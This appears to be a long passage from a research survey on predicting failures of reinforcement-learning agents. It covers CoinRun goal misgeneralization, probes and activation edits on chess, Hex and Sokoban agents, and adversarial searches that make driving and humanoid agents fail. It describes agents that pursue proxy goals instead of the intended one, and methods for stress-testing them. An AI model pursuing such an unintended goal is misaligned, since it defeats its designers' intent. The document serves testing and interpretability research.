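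The team tested the idea by training two agents for each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated, for each agent, how many of its eight main features made sense. The percentages below are averages over the agents and, in the last column, over both researchers:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
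| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels, so training performance did not reveal the differences. The ratings are rough, though. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The team describes the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

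If the hypothesis is right, the agents that most need testing may be the hardest to read. An agent trained on 100 levels fails more than a third of new ones, and its features do little to explain why. The failures are easy to find, however, because running the agent on seven new levels gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Hilton's team raised the open question of whether unreadable features predict that an agent will do badly in new situations. A tester could check this by ranking agents by readability before running them on new levels.

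Training can also be varied in some respects but not others. CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, even across 100,000 levels. By the same hypothesis, a network trained on these levels is unlikely to develop separate features for the coin and the end of the level.

### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then ran them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward specified. Running into a buzzsaw on an unfamiliar level is a different kind of failure, because the agent lacks the skill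 to avoid it.

The agents sometimes picked up the coin because it was in their way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 altered levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show their agent jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it.

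Ordinary levels cannot expose this failure, however many a tester runs, because running to the end of the level always collects the coin too. Once the tester moves the coin, about 41% of episodes end without the agent collecting it, so six episodes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. The hard part is thinking to move the coin, and inspecting the agent could have helped with that.

Small changes in training largely prevented the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents failed this way less often when the training method favoured levels on which they fell furthest short of the best possible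 return.

### What attribution showed afterwards

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the agent from Hilton's team on levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coins too. Inspecting the agent on ordinary levels would probably have reassured a tester, because it had a clear coin feature and coins raised its value estimate.

jbkjr and Langosco then applied the team's attribution tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Only one feature had responded to coins on ordinary levels, but several did on the altered ones, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or patches of coloured ground. They call these results "somewhat inconclusive" because the network still reacted to the coin in some way.

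In a comment on their post, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as heading for the end of the level, but questioned their use of the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. If the coin still affected the value estimate but more weakly, the factorization might have dropped the coin feature in favour of something stronger. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the altered ones.

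He also pointed out that an attribution, which is an activation multiplied by an average gradient, can shrink for two reasons. The coin feature may respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or it may respond as before but have less effect on the value. The agent had also trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a later version without the squares that show the agent's speed, so some of the change in the features may have nothing to do with the coin.

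### The critic wanted the wall, the actor went right

Langosco and colleagues avoided the problem of choosing features by reading the critic's output directly. They compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic was wrong in the same way as the policy, and its estimates were high at the end even when the agent had left the coin behind. A tester looking for states with a low value would have missed the failure. The tester could have found it from the value error, but only after moving the coin and running the agent.

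They also drew gradient maps of the value estimate, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps did this on ordinary levels as well as altered ones, so they offered a weak clue to the failure before anyone moved the coin. Langosco and colleagues found the signs hard to interpret and concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps also describe the critic, which does not choose the actions.

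To find out what the actor had learned, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could run through. The critic gave the highest values to states where the agent was just in front of the wall. If the actor had the same goal, it should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, it ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it. Apparently the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, even though they shared a convolutional network. A tester who used the critic to predict the agent's behaviour would have been right when the coin was moved, but wrong when the agent could run through the wall.

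Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether signals from inside the agent could be used to detect when the coin was in the wrong place. They let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for an action whenever it was uncertain, and measured uncertainty in five ways from its action probabilities or logits. With these measures, the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. With an anomaly detector that read its second-to-last layer, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but its requests did not correlate with the appearance of the coin. Asking at random times worked better than all five uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detector.

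They then trained two helpers directly on the altered levels to decide when to ask for help. The helper given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and tended to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This may be too strong, because coins often lay on ledges, so the helper could do well enough by asking there without detecting the coin. It also received features from only one late layer, whereas Hilton's team found the coin feature in a convolutional layer in the middle of their network. Perhaps an agent can detect the coin in an earlier layer and lose the information before it reaches the actor.

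### Explanation or prediction?

In this case, inspecting the agent with attribution explained its failure afterwards but did not predict it. The idea of moving the coin came from a general argument that an agent may learn any goal that coincides with the reward during training. The clearest findings about what the agent had learned came from changing the game or comparing value estimates with and without a coin.

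To explain the odd signs in their attributions, Hilton's team noted that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. This brought them close to a test that would separate the two and show which one the agent followed. But anyone who read the rules of the game could have thought of that test without looking inside the network.

Comparing value estimates is the best example of how inspection could have helped in advance. A tester could have taken images from the end of ordinary levels, painted out the coin, and queried the critic without running an episode. A value estimate that hardly changed would have been a good reason to move the coin in the game next. The tester would still have had to think of painting out the coin, but a program could do the same for every kind of object.

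### Asking for the prediction first

Hilton suggests choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on altered ones. This would take little work and would show whether the coin feature stops activating or still activates but no longer influences the agent. The result would improve the explanation of a known failure. To test whether inspection can predict unknown failures, the people who inspect an agent have to write down their predictions before anyone runs it on altered levels.

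People who predict an agent's behaviour by inspecting it should compete against people who know only how it was trained, since that can be enough to predict a lot. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with a second goal in a later stage of training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. To predict these choices, they simulated how training would change ten numbers, one for the value of each colour or shape. This method, which doesn't involve inspecting the agents' internals, predicted the choices better than the simpler methods they tried. It could predict the choices of agents trained in two stages even when it was fitted only to agents trained in one.

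Such rules may not carry over to other agents. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more to that agent. Inspecting an agent would be most useful where, as here, its training doesn't make clear which feature it will follow.

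A fair contest would therefore include agents whose behaviour is hard to guess from their training. An experimenter could place the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, and vary that share between agents, so that some learn to follow the coin and others still run to the end. One team of testers would get the weights and ordinary levels, another only a description of the training, and a third only recordings of ordinary play. Nobody would tell the teams that the coin was the object to move, because working that out was the hard part in CoinRun. Each team would propose the same number of changes to the game and predict how each agent would respond. The contest needs some agents that follow the coin, because otherwise a team could score well by predicting the same failure every time.

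## What probes for concepts and plans add to tests of behaviour

Hilton's team started from whatever features the CoinRun network had and named them afterwards. With a probe, the tester starts from a concept, such as "the opponent threatens checkmate" or "this box will move left", and trains a small model to predict it from the agent's activations. If the activations misrepresent something the agent needs, the agent may be about to fail. Researchers have probed agents that play chess, Hex and the puzzle game Sokoban, and some also tested the same agents' behaviour.

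### How a linear probe works

Let z be the list of activations in one layer of the network when the agent is in a particular state. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w·z + b for a concept with a numerical value

g(z) = σ(w·z + b) for a yes-or-no concept

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The agent's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only w and b.

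For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the researchers recorded the network's activations on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A program calculated the true value c of each concept in each position. Training then minimised

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

plus a similar small penalty on b. The first term is the average squared error over the N positions. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, which matters because each layer has 16,384 activations, and a probe with that many free weights could fit accidental patterns. The researchers scored the probes on positions they had kept out of training. They also kept the probes simple on purpose. A large enough model could learn to detect a checkmate threat from the board by itself, and its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero.

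Probes for numerical concepts were scored by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. About halfway through the network, they predicted the overall evaluation by the chess engine Stockfish 8 with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move. They did badly on some other concepts, many of them about pawns. A low score can come from the probe's design rather than a blind spot in the agent, because the penalty on the probe's weights makes it harder to predict any concept that the network spreads over many squares.

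A probe's errors can be misleading too. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore such captures because its search deals with them, so the scores used as the true values here were arguably less accurate than the probe's predictions.

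### What to compare a probe with

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, and the chess and Hex studies used several:

- The same probe can be trained on the raw board. A network cannot add information about a position that the board lacks, but it can put the information into a form that a simple probe can read. The gain over the raw board measures how much the network has done.
- A network with random weights makes a stricter comparison in one respect, because even random weights spread the input over many more numbers, and this can make a concept easier to read. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report a probe that predicted a future move with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on a random one.
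- Random labels replace the concept with arbitrary numbers. If the probe can predict these on new positions, something is wrong with the experiment.
- Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, shuffled the cells of every board in the same way. The shuffled boards hold the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in the game. The drop in accuracy from real to shuffled boards is the probe's selectivity.

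A probe that passes all these checks shows that the network has made a concept easy to read. The agent may still ignore it.

### Why an agent may not use what a probe reads

A probe can detect information that the agent doesn't use to choose its actions. Suppose a layer has two activations. The second is 1 when a wall blocks the way and 0 otherwise, but the next layer computes the action from the first alone. A probe with weights (0, 1) detects the wall perfectly, even though the agent walks into it. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept in the positions used to train it.

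Experimenters can't always test whether an agent uses a concept by changing the game state, because the change may affect something else too. For example, if a chess queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Experimenters can instead edit the agent's activations for the concept and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

The most detailed experiments of this kind are on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next, and it has no built-in planning procedure. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans in the agent's activations, and changed its behaviour by editing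 them on 200 simple, hand-designed levels.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this on difficult standard levels. For each square, one of their probes predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it, if any. Joined together, the predictions form a path for each box, and the probe got over 90% of box moves right 50 steps in advance. To make the probe give a different direction, they changed the activations h to

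h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

where p holds the probe's weights for the new direction and α is the output they wanted. This is the smallest change that achieves it. With p = (3, 4) and h = (−1, 2), the probe's output is 5. To raise it to 30, the formula adds (3, 4) to h, which gives (2, 6), and 3 × 2 + 4 × 6 is indeed 30. They also set the outputs for the other directions to zero.

The next table shows how well four probes predicted behaviour and how often the agent followed an edit. F1 measures accuracy and penalises both misses and false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if the agent followed at least one of the available alternatives.

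| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits followed, average | Edits followed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent mostly ignored edits to three of the four concepts, although two of these had F1 scores above 70. But an edit can also fail because it changes the wrong activations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network's channels by hand and found that many represent movement in one direction. Directly editing the agent-direction channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Editing the box and agent channels together redirected it in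 88.1% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. The probes had given some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold the path cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they repeated the test with a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

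Edits also gave only partial control over the maze agent, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar difficulty in steering a language model.

Interventions need controls as much as probes do, because an edit that damages the activations will also change what the agent does. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends checking that an edit leaves unrelated information intact and comparing it with random and wrongly targeted edits. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, supports judging an edit by whether it moves the robot towards the intended goal, since a change of action alone may mean nothing.

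### Probes and behavioural tests on the same Hex agent

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 × 9 board. They chose nine patterns that players learn. Seven are useful connections, such as the bridge, where two pieces share two empty neighbours. If the opponent takes one, the player joins the pieces by taking the other. The other two patterns contain cells that a player shouldn't bother to fill. A dead cell, for instance, can't affect the result, whoever fills it.

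For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues trained probes on about 2,000 generated boards and wrote 100 behavioural tests. In a test of the bridge, the bridge is connected to the edges of the board, and the opponent has a chain one move from winning. The opponent then attacks the bridge, and the agent loses unless it makes the right reply. The threat is necessary because this agent gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. In one position that it had virtually won, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 games. Without the threat, a tester might mistake such a delay for a failure to recognise the bridge.

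By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connections to win. The probes detected dead and captured cells less accurately than the connections, and the agent wasted a move on such a cell in 25% of the tests involving them. The agent therefore played worse on the concepts that the probes detected less accurately, as one would expect on the inspection view.

However, a wasted move in a won game isn't a failure as defined here, since the agent still wins. The reward gives the agent no reason to avoid such moves or to represent the cells clearly, which could explain both results without one causing the other. The probes for two kinds of ladder (a sequence of forced moves along an edge) also had low selectivity, because they could detect ladders even on the shuffled boards. A tester who ranked the patterns by selectivity would have expected trouble with ladders, but the agent handled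 them.

Timing during training also makes it harder to predict behaviour from probes. The agent began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probes became more accurate, apparently because its tree search found the right moves first and the network then learned them from the search. A tester who relied on the probes at that stage would have underestimated the complete agent.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the agent makes mistakes on the particular boards where its network misses a pattern. This is the most important comparison for a tester, and it would require little change to the two sets of boards they built.

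### A chess network that finds the right move and drops it

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero, without the search. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can examine what it stores on a particular square. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line. To focus on positions that require looking ahead, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

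Their main technique was activation patching. They changed one detail of a position, such as adding a pawn, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this made the network favour its original move less, the activations they replaced had held information used to choose that move. They picked changes that affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's, since a shallow rule of thumb would probably miss those changes too.

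The square where the player's second move will land turned out to be unusually important. This move, which the 92% probe reads, comes after the opponent's reply and is the third in the line. Patching its destination square in a middle layer cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of 6.6 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, cut the odds by a factor of only 1.7. Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection through which information from this square seems to reach the first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and over several alternative lines.

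Jenner and colleagues removed every puzzle that Leela got wrong, so their study could establish look-ahead but could not link it to failure. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the wrong answers in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used a version of the logit lens, which passes an intermediate layer's activations straight to the output, skipping the remaining layers, to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

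The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and blocking the connection that Jenner and colleagues found made the correct first move less likely. The plan therefore influenced the output, but something else outweighed it. A tester who read the correct plan from the activations would have predicted the wrong move.

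Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers biased the network towards safe play, because 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice. They adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

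Sandmann and colleagues needed the puzzle answers to find these failures. Without them, a tester could flag every position where the last layer changes the preferred move, but most of these would probably be false alarms, since the last layer makes the network much stronger overall. Comparing the value head with the policy head looks more promising. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a better winning chance to the position after the correct move than to the one after the move the network chose. A tester could query the value head after every legal move and collect the positions where it favours a different move from the policy head. This requires no probe or white-box access. Its usefulness depends on how often the two heads favour different moves when the policy head is right, which they do not report.

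The complete engine does much the same thing when it searches, and with enough search it solves the forgotten puzzles. The flaw then makes the engine use more computation but doesn't make it lose the game.

### Did the findings predict a failure?

A probe helps to find failures if its findings point to a situation in which the agent fails, someone builds that situation, and the agent does fail there. The studies compare as follows:

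| Study | Did the internal findings predict a failure? | Did the researchers build the situation? | Did the agent fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* | No | No | Not tried |
| Lovering and colleagues, Hex | No, they tested every concept regardless of its probe | Yes | It wasted moves but did not lose |
| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | No | No | They excluded failures |
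| Sandmann and colleagues, Leela | No, they identified the failures from known answers | No, they used existing puzzles | Yes |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | No | They built levels to test their edits | Not the aim |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), Sokoban | No | Yes, long zigzag levels | Yes, from size 16 × 16 |
| Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), Sokoban | They predicted a detour | They report using the mechanism to cause one | It took the longer path |
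| Mini and colleagues, maze | No | They altered the goal channels to steer the agent | Only in the sense that they had redirected it |

The maze agent also shows that a tester can think of some tests without a probe. Its training mazes always had the cheese within the 5 × 5 area at the top right, so a tester who knew this would try putting the cheese somewhere else.

Taufeeque and colleagues needed their probes to stress-test a Sokoban agent on large zigzag levels. The agent can't accept levels larger than 10 × 10, so they replaced its output stage with probes that work at any size. The modified agent solved zigzags up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however long it had to think. The 2025 study suggests that it failed because the network couldn't keep long paths stable. The network builds paths square by square, and strengthening the connections that do this by a factor of 1.4 helped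 it maintain longer paths and solve a 40 × 40 level.

The detour comes closest to a case where inspecting the agent's internals predicted its behaviour. The 2025 study found that the path channels do not record how long a path is. The agent usually takes the shorter of two paths only because the shorter one links the box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they exploited this to make the agent take the longer path. Each extra step reduces the reward by only 0.1 points, so this flaw rarely makes the agent fail.

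The 2024 study also suggests a possible warning sign that nobody has tested. The agent solves 4.7% more levels when it gets six extra steps to think before its first move. In levels that it solves only with this extra time, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. During the extra steps, the plan that the probe reads becomes longer and more accurate. A tester could therefore look for levels where the agent makes its first push before the predicted path connects every box to a target. The sign won't be reliable, because the agent partly compensates for poor plans by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, which it tends to do when its plan is less accurate than usual.

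### An illustration: a wall on the intended path

This invented example shows how a tester could use a probe to look for a possible failure. A Sokoban box has to move four squares right and two squares down, and it can go right first or down first. The probe decodes a plan to push it right four times and then down twice. After the agent has pushed the box two squares right, the tester puts a wall immediately to the right of the box. The box can still reach the target by going down first and then right, with no more pushes than before. The tester uses a solver to confirm that the level is still solvable, so any failure from this point is avoidable.

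The tester then lets the agent continue and keeps reading the probe:

| | The box takes the other route | The box never reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| **The probe shows a new path** | The agent revised its plan and followed it. | The agent revised its plan but did not carry it out. |
| **The probe shows the old path** | The probe is not reading what drives the agent. | The agent did not revise its plan. |

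If the agent fails, the tester should start it afresh from the same position, with the wall already there and a few steps to think. A success would suggest that activations left over from the old plan caused the failure. If it fails again, the position may simply be too hard for it. A second control would put a wall just as suddenly on a square that the path does not use, in case any sudden change confuses the agent. (Walls never appear during ordinary Sokoban levels, so a failure matters mainly for agents that will meet moving obstacles.)

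The Sokoban studies give some reason to think the agent would cope. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's activations to impose a bad plan. When they stopped, the agent usually dropped that plan and found a better one. According to the 2025 study, an obstacle produces negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. Erasing the path takes time, so the tester should vary how far ahead of the box the wall appears.

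The tester doesn't really need the probe to choose where to put the wall. If the agent always takes its most likely action, the tester can run the level once, note the path, then restart and block it. The extra episode takes almost no time in a simulator. The probe would be more helpful for placing the wall with a physical robot that can't repeat a run exactly. In the simulator, it is mainly useful for distinguishing the two kinds of failure in the table.

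### Matching probe errors with failures, board by board

Running the probe and the behavioural test on the same boards in the Hex experiment could settle much of this. Suppose the agent fails 2% of the tests where the probe finds the bridge and 10% of those where the probe misses it. Testing about 140 boards of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the probe misses one bridge in twenty, the tester would have to run the probe on about 2,800 boards to find enough misses, but would need to run the behavioural test on only 280 of them.

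The experimenter should also select the same number of boards by low value estimate, and the same number by high policy uncertainty. Neither measure requires training a probe, and boards that are difficult for any reason may well score badly on both measures and on the probe. The probe is worth the effort only if it finds failures that these simpler measures miss.

To test whether missing the bridge causes the losses, the experimenter could take the lost boards where the probe didn't detect the bridge and edit the activations until it does. If missing the bridge is the cause, the agent should then win more of these boards than after a random edit of the same size. The experimenter should run the test with the search on and off, because the search may already correct the network's mistakes. If the edits help but the probe still finds no more failures than the value estimate does, probes would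 be useful for repairing an agent but not for choosing its tests.

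## How far a search from outside gets without understanding the agent

Any method that looks inside an agent has to be judged against searches that only look at what happens when the agent runs. Uesato and colleagues used one such search to make a simulated humanoid fall, and typically needed 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Another search found a way to beat a Go program that plays far better than any human. An agent that almost never fails gives a search hardly any failures to learn from, so these methods all need some other source of guidance.

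### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor, f(x), to estimate the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. The predictor is therefore the value function of an imagined adversary that is rewarded when the agent fails.

The predictors were trained on records of the agents' own training. Each record gave the starting condition, how far training had got, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether the episode ended in failure. The experimenters left out early training, when the agents failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. The driving predictor was a small neural network. The humanoid predictor looked up the 32 most similar poses in the records and averaged their outcomes, giving closer poses more weight. It tended to assign a higher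 risk to poses unlike any in the records.

The search then repeats these steps until the agent fails:

1. Draw a batch of starting conditions from the natural distribution (1,000 tracks for the driver or 10,000 poses for the humanoid).
2. Calculate f for each one, which takes almost no time.
3. Run the agent once from the condition with the highest f.

Drawing a new batch each time protects the search from errors in the predictor. If the predictor wrongly rates one harmless track as the most dangerous of all, the search wastes an episode on it only when that track is in the batch.

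They tested five agents in each task. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range in brackets:

| | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No better than random | 5 (3–11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times |

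The replay method, which needs no predictor, starts the agent from the conditions in which it failed during training, most recent first. It helped with most of the humanoid agents but found no failures for one of them. An agent can learn to cope with the particular poses that once made it fall and still fall from similar ones.

With the predictor, the humanoid search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, though training the predictor took another 70 minutes. With ten times as many candidates in each batch, the median fell to 3 episodes for driving and 11 for the humanoid, so the predictor's ranking was still useful among the top-ranked candidates. Inspecting the agent could therefore save little more time in these two tasks. If reading the agent's internals reduced the humanoid search from 33 episodes to 10, the tester would save about four minutes.

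### Estimating how often the agent fails

The search deliberately picks bad starting conditions, so the agent fails much more often during the search than it would in use. Importance sampling can correct for this. The tester draws starting conditions from a biased distribution q(x) instead of the natural one, d(x), and gives each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xₜ)cₜ, where w(x) = d(x)/q(x)

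Here cₜ is 1 if episode t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester draws a condition 20 times as often as it naturally occurs, each failure from it counts as a twentieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any q that gives some chance to every condition from which the agent can fail, though a badly chosen q makes it noisier.

The noise depends on the average of w²c, which works out as

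∫ d(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx

Drawing one kind of condition more often reduces its contribution to this integral but leaves fewer episodes for the others. The integral is smallest when q(x) is proportional to d(x)√f(x). To sample from this q, the tester draws a condition from the natural distribution d and keeps it with probability √f(x).

Suppose the agent fails with probability 0.01 from 1% of starting conditions, and with probability 0.00001 from all the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about one in 9,100 episodes. The square roots of the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.00316, so the share of hard conditions in the biased sample is

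0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00316) ≈ 24%

With a perfect predictor, the possible ways of drawing conditions compare as follows:

| How the tester draws conditions | Share of hard ones | Episodes per failure | Episodes to estimate the rate to about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 9,100 | 910,000 |
| In proportion to √f | 24% | 410 | 141,000 |
| In proportion to f | 91% | 110 | 910,000 |
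| Only those with the highest f | 100% | 100 | Impossible |

Drawing in proportion to f finds failures quickly but estimates the failure rate no better than random testing does. The easy conditions cause 9% of all failures, but they make up so little of the sample that each failure from one of them has a weight of 11. One such failure more or less therefore changes the estimate a lot. A tester should use one method to find a failure and another to measure how common failures are.

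Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes they needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Using the predictor reduced the number from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from about 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid, which is 14 and 34 times fewer. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, but the accurate estimates suggest that the predictor had not missed any common type of failure, which the search doesn't test. If it had badly underestimated the risk in some conditions where the agent fails, failures from those conditions would have received huge weights and made the estimates inaccurate.

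They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. With the predictor, they quickly found the weak versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

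### What if the weaker versions fail differently?

The assumption that weaker versions of an agent fail in related ways held well enough in these two tasks, but it could fail in others. Suppose the early, slower versions of a driving agent crashed only on sharp bends. Late in training, the agent learns to take gentle bends at full speed and sometimes slides off the road there. A predictor trained on the earlier versions' records would rate gentle bends as safe, so the search would keep trying sharp bends, which the agent now handles well.

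Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. In the worst case, this takes twice as many episodes as random testing alone. If the random tests find failures, the tester can check the predictor's rating for each one. Low ratings would be a sign that the agent has learned a new way to fail.

### Searches guided by near misses

A tester without records of training can look for near misses instead. Fuzzing, a common software testing technique, changes ordinary inputs at random, then makes further changes to the results that seem promising. For an agent, the inputs can be starting states. A fuzzer might keep a state if the agent earns less reward from it than before, or passes through situations that are new to the search. MDPFuzz, a tool from 2022, takes a similar approach. Like the agent's own value estimates, this guidance is only as good as the reward. If the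 reward doesn't drop as the agent gets closer to failure, it can't guide the fuzzer there.

A tester can also design a measure of near misses for the task, as Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) did in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*. They tested two neural networks that drive a car behind another one on a motorway and try to stay two seconds behind it. One had learned by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The adversary drove the car in front and had only black-box access to the network it was testing. Its reward was

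min(1/h, 100)

where h is the gap between the cars in seconds. The reward rises as the gap closes, so the adversary can learn from every episode, including those without a collision. Limits on its speed and acceleration kept its driving plausible.

For each network and each speed range, the experimenters trained five adversaries for 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes. The table gives the average number of collisions per adversary:

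| Speed of the car in front (metres per second) | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30, as in the networks' training | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

The collisions exposed a simple flaw in the imitation network. It kept accelerating whenever the gap was above two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. The adversaries learned to create a large gap, wait until the network was accelerating hard to close it, then brake as sharply as they could.

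Both networks had earlier completed ten hours of simulated driving without a collision, behind a car whose movements people had designed. The imitation network looked safer in those tests. Comparing them with the adversarial search isn't fair, because the adversaries drove for more than 8,000 simulated hours in total. In the networks' training range, an adversary needed an average of 563 episodes, or up to 47 hours of driving, to cause its first collision with the imitation network. Kuutti and colleagues did not report what random driving would have found in the same time.

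Each adversary also tended to settle on one way of causing collisions, and different adversaries settled on different ones. A tester who wants a list of weaknesses therefore has to repeat the search several times.

### The attack on KataGo

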